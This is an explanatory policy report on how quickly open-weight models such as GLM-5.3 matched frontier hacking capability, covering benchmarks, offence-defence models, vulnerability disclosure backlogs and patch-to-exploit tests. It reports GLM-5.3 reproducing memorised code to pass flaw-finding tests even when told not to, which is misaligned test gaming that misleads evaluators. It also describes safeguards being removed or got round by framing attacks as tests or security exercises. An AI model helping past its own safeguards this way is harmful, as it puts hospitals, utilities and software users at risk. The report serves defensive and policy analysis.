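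These results made the open-weight models look far behind the new frontier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023. In July, a month before GLM-5.3 was released, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

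Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. The weights of GLM-5.3 were public by 28 August (the later of two reported dates), 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Whether the capability spread in that time depends on how close the two models are. Kumari reports that Anthropic compared them on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a private Anthropic benchmark in which a model tries to seize control of a running program, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

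Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on practical work. With less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. That took 20 minutes of a researcher's time, eight hours of work by the model and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This shows that someone who knows what to ask for no longer needs to spend much time or money, but it leaves open what a complete beginner could do, because the researcher chose the task and supplied the public information.

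Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous supports its argument for controlled access. But Anthropic gains little commercially by telling customers that a downloadable model nearly equals one it had kept for selected partners, which makes the comparison somewhat more believable.

CAISI was more cautious. On 17 September, it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier. That estimate averages several benchmarks, so it doesn't imply that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its findings broadly agreed with CAISI's, and the dates fit, since four months before GLM-5.3 was April.

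Barry's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. A lag of six to seven months would mean that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits for one kind of software but was weaker at hacking overall. "Under five months" is therefore a fair estimate of the lag for that skill, but probably too short for hacking in general.

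Closed models had also improved by August. Anthropic's count for GLM-5.3 works out at five complete exploits per 41 attempts, while the strongest US models in the July tests succeeded on 20 of the 41 flaws. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have run the benchmark differently. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA. The leading developers were still ahead, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but the existence of a better model by November did not make a browser that was vulnerable to Mythos Preview in April any safer.

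The 143 days helped some defenders more than others. Kumari reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Software makers outside the programme may have benefited from these findings, but they could not search their own code with the model. Attackers could soon use GLM-5.3 without its refusals, because several developers published modified versions within days of its launch. When Anthropic made its own modified version, refusal rates on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%.

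### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from tests that are too easy. A test can't fully measure the gap between two models that both score near the maximum. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had this problem, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Anthropic says that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it properly. ExploitBench was one of the benchmarks that replaced the easier ones.

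Whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lags behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both models. It trailed both on ExploitBench, so someone using only CyberGym would miss the remaining lag.

How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as the tasks it includes. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by passing early milestones, but it never finished an exploit. Partial progress is of little use to an attacker who needs to take over a machine, though a skilled attacker might be able to finish the exploit by hand. When a model stalls halfway through a long attack such as The Last Ones, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. If it lost track, better software around the model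 might be enough to get it moving again.

A lag in months is also an unreliable measure of the gap in ability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months in general ability corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, and different companies take turns in the lead, so the same lag can mean a small difference in ability or a large one. The estimates in the table also measure only how old the closed models are that open-weight developers have just matched, not how long today's best closed model will remain unmatched. After an unusually large jump, the next lag could easily be longer.

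The way testers set up the models also affects the comparison. AISI made no extra effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and says it has probably underestimated them slightly. In the Kimi K3 tests, the institutes turned off the external safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for a government asking how far behind the technology is. But an attacker without special access can use only the public versions of the US models, which have their safeguards switched on, so a downloaded model may already be the most useful one available to them.

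### What the tests leave out

Models can do well on tests of finding software flaws by remembering the original code. Irregular, a security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can look for what has changed, which won't work on a company's private code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the scores of both open and closed models are less reliable, and open models' lag isn't necessarily longer than it looks.

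Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3, but it did not present this gap as an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

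Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones, at least when someone is defending them. Nobody defends the network in The Last Ones, alarms have no consequences, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, if someone directs it to and provides initial access. Many schools and clinics have such networks. The run is much weaker evidence that the model could attack a bank with a security team on duty.

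### Biology

None of these hacking estimates can be applied to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. A single model's lag can vary by subject, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. Developers may catch up more easily in hacking because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works, and a model can practise thousands of times. A biology experiment takes days or weeks and needs a laboratory.

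CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions and found that its safeguards blocked fewer of them than those of the US comparison models. This shows how readily the model answers, not how much it knows or whether its answers would help anyone in a laboratory. Properly measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones would require running the same uplift trials on both. General indexes such as Epoch AI's give a rough idea of when open-weight models catch up in reading and reasoning about science, but laboratory work also depends on manual skill, equipment and materials.

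Specialised biology models may spread much faster than general ones. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing of GPT-3 to train. A university group could afford that, so cost delays rivals far less than it does for frontier general models. Developers of protein models also typically publish the weights, and when they do so at launch there is no lag. The adaptation buffer then depends entirely on someone recognising the danger before the release.

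## When defence can keep up with attack

After attackers get a capable model, defenders can still limit how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how much damage each one does. Whether that is enough depends partly on how quickly people can act on what AI models find, and on what they are protecting. Software that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so defenders could in principle repair them all, but they have no equivalent way to finish defending against a virus that spreads from person to person.

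### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps. Someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider consequences follow. Developer safeguards act on development and access, while avoidance, defence and remedy act on the later steps.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the target is a power grid, the initial harm is a blackout, and the consequences include deaths and economic losses.

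| Type of measure | What it takes as given | What it reduces | Examples from the infrastructure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attackers can get the capability | How often people use it to attack | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Someone attacks | The chance that the attack causes the initial harm | AI tools that find and repair flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
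| Remedy | The initial harm happens | The damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

Bernardi and colleagues count prosecution as avoidance, even though it comes after an attack, because the threat of punishment discourages people from attacking. The labels also depend on which harm is being considered. Dividing a company's network into sealed sections counts as a defence against the blackout but as a remedy for the break-in.

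Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle for choosing between measures, and don't claim that these particular ones are the best. The cycle is to assess the risks, identify and evaluate possible responses, then implement some of them and measure how well they work. A government worried about its power grid might begin by testing whether current models can attack power companies' control systems. It would then compare responses by cost, likely effect and how much they interfere with useful activity. After a year, it might find that the warnings reached large power companies but not small ones, and change the scheme.

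Some of this work can start before attackers have the capability. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread. But people can be slow to act on a danger they understand. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its effects were widely known. With AI, defenders may have to assess a threat, choose a response and put it in place within a few months.

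### How much defence cancels a rise in attacks

Avoidance, defence and remedy each reduce a different term in the formula that Clymer and colleagues used for their safety case:

*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success*

Suppose a country's hospitals face 100 ransomware attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and each success costs €2 million. The expected harm is €20 million a year. An open-weight model then makes attacks so cheap that attempts rise fivefold. All the numbers here are invented.

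| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 100 | 10% | €2 million | €20 million |
| Five times as many attempts, no response | 500 | 10% | €2 million | €100 million |
| Better defence only | 500 | 2% | €2 million | €20 million |
| Better remedy only | 500 | 10% | €0.4 million | €20 million |
| Both | 500 | 4% | €1 million | €20 million |

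To cancel the rise, the chance of success multiplied by the damage has to fall to a fifth of its old value. Hospitals would find it very hard to do that by reducing the chance of success alone. They could instead reduce it by 60% and halve the damage with better backups, and neither change would need to be extraordinary. If the model also doubled each attacker's chance of success, expected harm would rise tenfold without a response, and hospitals would need to cut the product to a tenth of its new value.

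The formula treats the three terms as independent, but in practice they affect each other. Gangs that fail more often, or collect fewer ransoms, earn less and may attempt fewer attacks, which helps defenders. But an attacker with a cheap AI agent can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts on the same hospital would give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

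### Why investment can favour attackers first and defenders later

AI gives both attackers and defenders better tools, so its effect on the offence–defence balance (the relative ease of attacking and defending) depends on what happens when both sides improve together. A common measure of this balance in military studies is the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's. If an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this measure assumes a constant ratio, so that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million of defences. They argue that the balance can change as spending grows, even if both sides increase their budgets at the same rate.

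For example, an army can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so completing the wall makes it much more than twice as useful. In 1940, Germany invaded France through areas that the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, did not cover.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who maintain the software. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them, and defenders find *D*. If neither number exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not is:

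*zero-days = A × (N − D) / N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders have missed. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Share missed by defenders | Zero-days available to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At low levels of effort, attackers and defenders each find a few, mostly different flaws, so more effort on both sides gives attackers more to exploit. Once defenders have found half the flaws, further increases on both sides help the defenders. If a piece of software had 100 flaws, attackers who put in twice as much effort as defenders would have 50 zero-days (flaws the defenders don't know about) when the defenders had found 50 flaws, but still none when the defenders had found all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive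 scaling.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries overlap only by chance, that programmers add no new flaws during the period, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap more or if flaws become harder to find. The assumption about new flaws matters more in the long run, because software keeps changing. Defenders reach the part of the curve that favours them only if they find most existing flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

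More overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find would favour defenders, because they would already know about more of the flaws that attackers found. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might increase this overlap, and there is now some evidence that they do. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how two security groups, using AI models from different companies, found the same two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. A third team then found one of the flaws in a single night. Its leader, Dan Lorenc, quoted in Zvi's *The Hackening*, says the team told a leading model little more than to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. But Lorenc already knew that something was wrong with PHP, so his team had an easier task than an attacker without that knowledge.

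Defenders who find the same flaws as attackers protect users only if they also fix those flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw counts as fixed as soon as a defender finds it, but attackers can use a real flaw until someone writes a fix and users install it. If AI leads both sides to the same flaws, attackers may find one while defenders are still fixing it.

The model also assumes that every defender invests something in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions this assumption for organisations with outdated security. If a company invests nothing, attackers keep everything they find there, however much other companies spend.

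Defenders cannot easily tell how close they are to the favourable part of the curve, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a count by Epoch AI in which the number of critical flaws found at some of the largest technology providers and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 in a typical month now. If defenders had found nearly all the flaws, the same effort should turn up fewer each month. The rise suggests that plenty remain, at least in software that people have only recently begun to search with AI.

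### Flaws that run out and pathogens that spread

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. Fully protecting a point stops any attack there. With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point. With less investment, they leave gaps that attackers can exploit. To succeed overall, an attack must succeed at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, an average of five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 50 get through when 100 face 100. The defenders could improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each missile, but if attack and defence then grew in proportion, more missiles would still get through. To stop every missile, the defenders would have to fire so many interceptors that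 they would get in each other's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens (organisms that cause disease) to later work, but their conditions help explain why biology may be harder to defend than software. One repair can fix a software flaw in every copy of the program, and copying the repair costs almost nothing. A vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, then given to each person separately, and it may not work against a different pathogen. A contagious pathogen also spreads without further effort from the attacker, so the damage from a single successful attack keeps growing as long as each infected person infects more than one other.

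The contrast is only partial, because some malicious software also spreads by itself. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and security, tools leaked from the US National Security Agency became WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both copied themselves between machines. But a hospital can disconnect or rebuild an infected computer, and the repaired machine can't be infected again through the same flaw.

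Pilz and colleagues argue that a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic substance designed with a weaker model, because designing a poison and designing its cure are different problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence for such a broad judgement, although the differences in cost and speed also suggest that attackers have the advantage.

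Defenders can improve their position with measures that work against many pathogens. Toner lists broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. A good mask filters the air whatever virus is in it, so defenders don't have to predict which pathogen an attacker will choose.

### Whether a stronger model can defend against a weaker one

Because the leading closed models are ahead of the open-weight ones, some people conclude that defenders will always have the better tool. Toner describes the idea as using GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking, or using one model's medical knowledge to make vaccines against viruses engineered with its predecessor. She thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases. Bernardi and colleagues also see potential in it, if leading models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit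 them.

The difficulty is that fixing a flaw involves more than writing a repair. Suppose that, without AI, finding a flaw takes 30 days and writing either a repair or an exploit takes another ten. Defenders then need another 60 days to test the repair, release it and get users to install it. These numbers are also invented.

| | Attacker's total | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 + 10 = 40 days | 30 + 10 + 60 = 100 days |
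| AI cuts finding and writing to one day each | 1 + 1 = 2 days | 1 + 1 + 60 = 62 days |

If both sides start on the same day, users are exposed for 60 days in either case. Giving the defenders a better model hardly helps, because almost all their remaining time goes on work that the model doesn't do. Starting more than 60 days before the attackers does help. Leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which would be enough here, but only for defenders who had access to the closed model throughout. An organisation that needs a year to install a repair would still be exposed.

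The War on the Rocks article, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, makes a similar case against relying on defensive AI. An attacker can act as soon as a model produces an exploit, while a defender has to go through procurement, testing, certification and sometimes regulatory approval. According to the article, software makers had by then repaired fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. This very early figure shows how far discovery had outpaced repair, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws they would eventually fix.

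The PHP flaws are a better test, because defenders had the stronger models and used them well. Security researchers privately reported the flaws in August 2026, and PHP's maintainers released the fix on 21 October after two months of work. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a security researcher at Vanderbilt University, calls this close to the best case. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. But Amazon saw someone trying to exploit them four days before the public announcement. Within days of the announcement, attackers were breaking into systems in several countries.

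Much of the delay and confusion involved people. Volunteers did a large part of the repair work, and Sundararajan notes that the official repair did not cover older versions of PHP. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that details of the flaws leaked more than 12 hours before the repair was due, after someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the attack. Several European governments took websites offline while they waited for the repair. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the repair process slow and manual, and said it would not keep up with the number of exploits he expected in the coming months. The stronger models helped defenders find the flaws before attackers did, but the repair took up most of that lead.

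Even a published fix can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox by using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

An attacker needs only one flaw to get past a single barrier, while the defender has to find them all. But a ransomware attack has to get past several barriers, so defenders don't need a better model than the attacker's at every stage. If an attack has four steps that the attacker can't work around and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 41% of the time. Reducing the chance of success at one step to 20% brings the attack's overall chance down to about 10%.

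### The case that open models help defenders

Defenders can also use open-weight models. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after an intrusion into its systems as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving more defenders the capabilities that attackers can already access.

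An older version of this argument concerns publishing software code. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's view that public code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publication prompts other programmers to improve the code. Armies have no such reason to publish maps of their minefields, because they would learn little from outsiders. Swire's reasoning applies to open-weight models only if the people who could repair the software use the models to do so.

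Open models have a strong advantage in cost. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports a test by the security company Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 looked for places where a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. It scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct, and the best Claude model tested scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth of what the leading models cost, so a small software maker could afford to run such a search often. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, stressed that finding flaws is much easier than turning them into working exploits, which no open-weight model could then do nearly as well as Mythos Preview. A model that is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them is more useful to defenders, who can repair a flaw without building an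 exploit for it. Two months later, GLM-5.3 had a mix of abilities less favourable to defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula helps clarify the dispute over open models. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, and a new model might raise the number a team can find from 10 to 50.

| Who has the model | Flaws found by defenders | Flaws found by attackers | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 10 | 9 |
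| Defenders only | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Both sides | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Attackers only | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Supporters of restricted access compare the second and third rows, where publishing the weights increases the number of zero-days from 5 to 25. Supporters of open models worry about the last row. If attackers can get an equivalent model anyway, a volunteer maintainer without access is much better off once everyone has it. Each comparison is correct under its own assumption about what attackers can get. Attackers already get some help from closed models. Mother Jones relays a report that hackers used models from several companies, including Anthropic, to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, partly by passing the work off as a harmless test.

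People also disagree about how much harm open release has done so far. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He expected more incidents but no sudden jump in risk, and noted that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this view but says he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead. The PHP flaws don't settle the dispute, since researchers found them with closed models. Two months without a disaster is also a short record, particularly if criminals need time to build tools around a new model.

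*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a critical assessment from Anthropic, accepts that the model can also help defenders. *The dual use gap* raises the harder question of which defenders benefit. A security company can put a free model to use in an afternoon, but a town's water utility may have nobody who could run it or fix the flaws it found.

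### What a defence needs if it is to work against any model

Once attackers can choose where to run a model, a defence has to work without help from the model's developer. It has to meet four conditions.

1. **It acts on a step every attacker must take.** Otherwise attackers go around it, as the German army went around the Maginot Line. Offline backups stop a gang from profiting by encrypting a hospital's files, but the gang can still steal patient records and threaten to publish them. The backups are a strong defence against one kind of extortion and no defence against the other. A measure that keeps intruders away from the records in the first place would help against both.

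2. **It needs no knowledge of the model used.** Some developers mark their models' output with a hidden pattern, called a watermark, so that others can recognise it. This fails when an attacker runs a model without the watermark. A bank that checks a large payment by calling the customer on a known number doesn't need to find out whether a person or a model wrote the request.

3. **It covers the weakest targets.** Suppose nine in ten hospitals cut an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%, while the rest do nothing. If attackers chose hospitals at random, the average chance would be 1.9%, and the 500 attempts in the earlier example would do €19 million of damage a year. If they found the unprotected hospitals and attacked only those, the damage would return to €100 million. AI agents make such a search cheaper. Measures that reach people automatically do better here than measures that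 depend on local staff. In October 2026, when a researcher exposed weak security keys that could let attackers impersonate websites, the major browsers could block the keys for their users through lists they keep up to date. Many Linux systems needed a software update, and some tools on Apple computers needed a manual fix.

4. **It is in place before the adaptation buffer ends.** Defenders have to count the time until the protection is working at the target, including testing, training and installation. Toner is not optimistic about cases where several new threats arrive within a few years, or where infrastructure companies find it extremely difficult to change their security practices. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner in time may still be able to disconnect it from the internet this week, and practise working without it.

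## Finding and repairing software flaws before they are exploited

Once every user of a program has installed the repair for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw, whatever AI model they have. Reaching that point takes several steps, and attackers can use the flaw until the last one is complete. AI models have made the first step, finding the flaw, much faster. They have also made it easier to study a published repair and work out how to attack people who haven't installed it yet. Most of the steps between finding a flaw and installing its repair still depend on people.

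### From discovery to installation

A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't know about, so called because they have had zero days to repair it. An N-day is a flaw that the maintainers have already disclosed or repaired but that remains on systems without the update, where *N* is the number of days since the disclosure or repair. Some flaws are in between for a while, because the maintainers know about them but the public doesn't. The two PHP flaws were in that state for about two months.

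The patch gap is the time between a repair becoming visible to outsiders and users installing it. For a closed-source program such as Windows, the gap begins when the company releases the update. For an open-source program such as Firefox, it usually begins earlier, because the developers publish code changes before they release a version that contains them.

The table follows a flaw through the whole process. Most of the timings come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on a flaw-finding programme; *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026); and a review by Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute.

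| Step | Who does it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, maintainers or attackers | One night for one of the teams that looked at PHP; decades for some old flaws |
| Validation | Security firms or maintainers, who reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | Varies with the number of reports waiting |
| Private disclosure | The finder tells the maintainers, and waits before telling the public | By convention 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes first |
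| Repair | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | Two weeks on average for serious flaws in Anthropic's programme; two months for PHP |
| Release | The software maker | A median of 19 days for 18 Firefox repairs; monthly for most Windows repairs |
| Installation | Users and IT departments | Up to 11 days on well-managed Windows devices; a median of 43 days for flaws that attackers are known to use |

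### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. The partners found at least 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those with the two highest severity ratings, high and critical. Meanwhile, Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The next table shows how far the flaws found in those projects had progressed towards repair by 22 May.

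| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws repaired | 75 |

Aspen Digital gives 1,587 as the number of confirmed serious flaws, but Anthropic reports that only 1,094 of those were serious. Of the findings the model rated as serious, roughly one in ten were false, and nearly four in ten were either false or less severe than the model had estimated. The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 that only the model had rated as serious, because some maintainers asked to see reports without waiting for a check, so the 530 are not all among the 1,094.

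Most of the backlog was at validation, where Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing repair and writes a detailed report. About 4,450 of the supposedly serious flaws were still waiting for this check. Another 827 had passed it, but Anthropic had not yet told the maintainers about them. Maintainers had received 455 that they had not yet repaired, as far as Anthropic knew. Hiring more people to validate flaws would have moved much of the queue to the maintainers, several of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

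These results give very different repair rates, depending on which flaws are counted. For serious flaws, the rate is 14% (75 of 530). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays a count from the same day that covers every severity. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had repaired 97 of them, which is the 6% cited by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Dividing the 97 repairs by all 23,019 findings gives 0.4%, but this is a poor measure of how maintainers are doing because it includes flaws that nobody has told them about.

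The security expert Bruce Schneier distrusts the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and objects that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust it without publishing details. Anthropic's update explains the low number of repairs by noting that most of the 90-day period was still to come and that it may have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep the details private until users are safe, but outsiders still can't check the totals. The average repair time of two weeks is also probably too low, since an average taken that early can include only the repairs that maintainers finished quickly.

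Organisations that fix their own code seem to do much better. Anthropic reports that customers used one of its publicly available models to repair over 2,100 flaws within three weeks after its Claude Security tool launched. These customers had paid staff and did not have to go through coordinated disclosure with strangers. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

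Even a well-staffed project has to spend time handling AI-generated bug reports and repairs. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's engineers as saying that, a few months earlier, many of these reports looked plausible but were wrong. Answering them took a long time, even though each could be generated in seconds. The reports then improved a great deal, but people still had to review the repairs. Root.cz's *Mozilla zpřísnila pravidla pro přispívání do Firefoxu* reports that in mid-November Mozilla began requiring most outside contributors to get approval before submitting a repair, because of the growing use of AI tools and the burden on its reviewers.

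### Turning a repair into an exploit

A repair shows where the flaw was, but attackers used to need time and rare skills to exploit it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the repair. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days (flaws first exploited after a repair was available).

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens this step. They chose 18 repaired flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model received the published code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the repair. It had no internet access and no written explanation of the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes, and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit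 took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, built working exploits for two.

Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release these repairs after they appeared in its public code. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case: it updates itself, and Mozilla works quickly. But they tested one component by itself, and an attacker would also have to get past the browser's other protections, bring victims to a malicious page and avoid detection.

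The researchers also tested 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so Mythos Preview had to work from the finished program. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model in the test built any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it took full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. IT departments use such ratings to decide which repairs to install first, so ratings that assume attackers are human could lead them to postpone urgent repairs.

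Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview, so these results did not show what an ordinary criminal could do. In the autumn, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI ran a similar test with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and the complete Firefox browser. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model each Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that would take a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

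GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each run could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues had described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

Early in 2026, Anthropic tried to get Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two crude exploits, which worked only because the test setup lacked some of a normal browser's protections. By autumn, a model that anyone could download was doing a harder task for about half as much per success, though the tasks differed enough that the costs are only roughly comparable.

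The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker would have to do some of this too, though only once. Besides the flaw revealed by a repair, the attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished one to get around Firefox's protections. Mozilla repaired the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

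The same approach failed against Google Chrome, again after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the approach might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. The cheap exploit that Anthropic's researchers built with GLM-5.3-Flash is a reason for caution, because one of the two public flaws it used was in Chrome, according to Kumari.

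### How long users are exposed

The danger to users depends on the difference between two times, both counted from the moment the repair becomes visible:

*exposure = installation time − exploit time*

If the result is negative, users have the repair before an exploit exists. The results above give some rough values.

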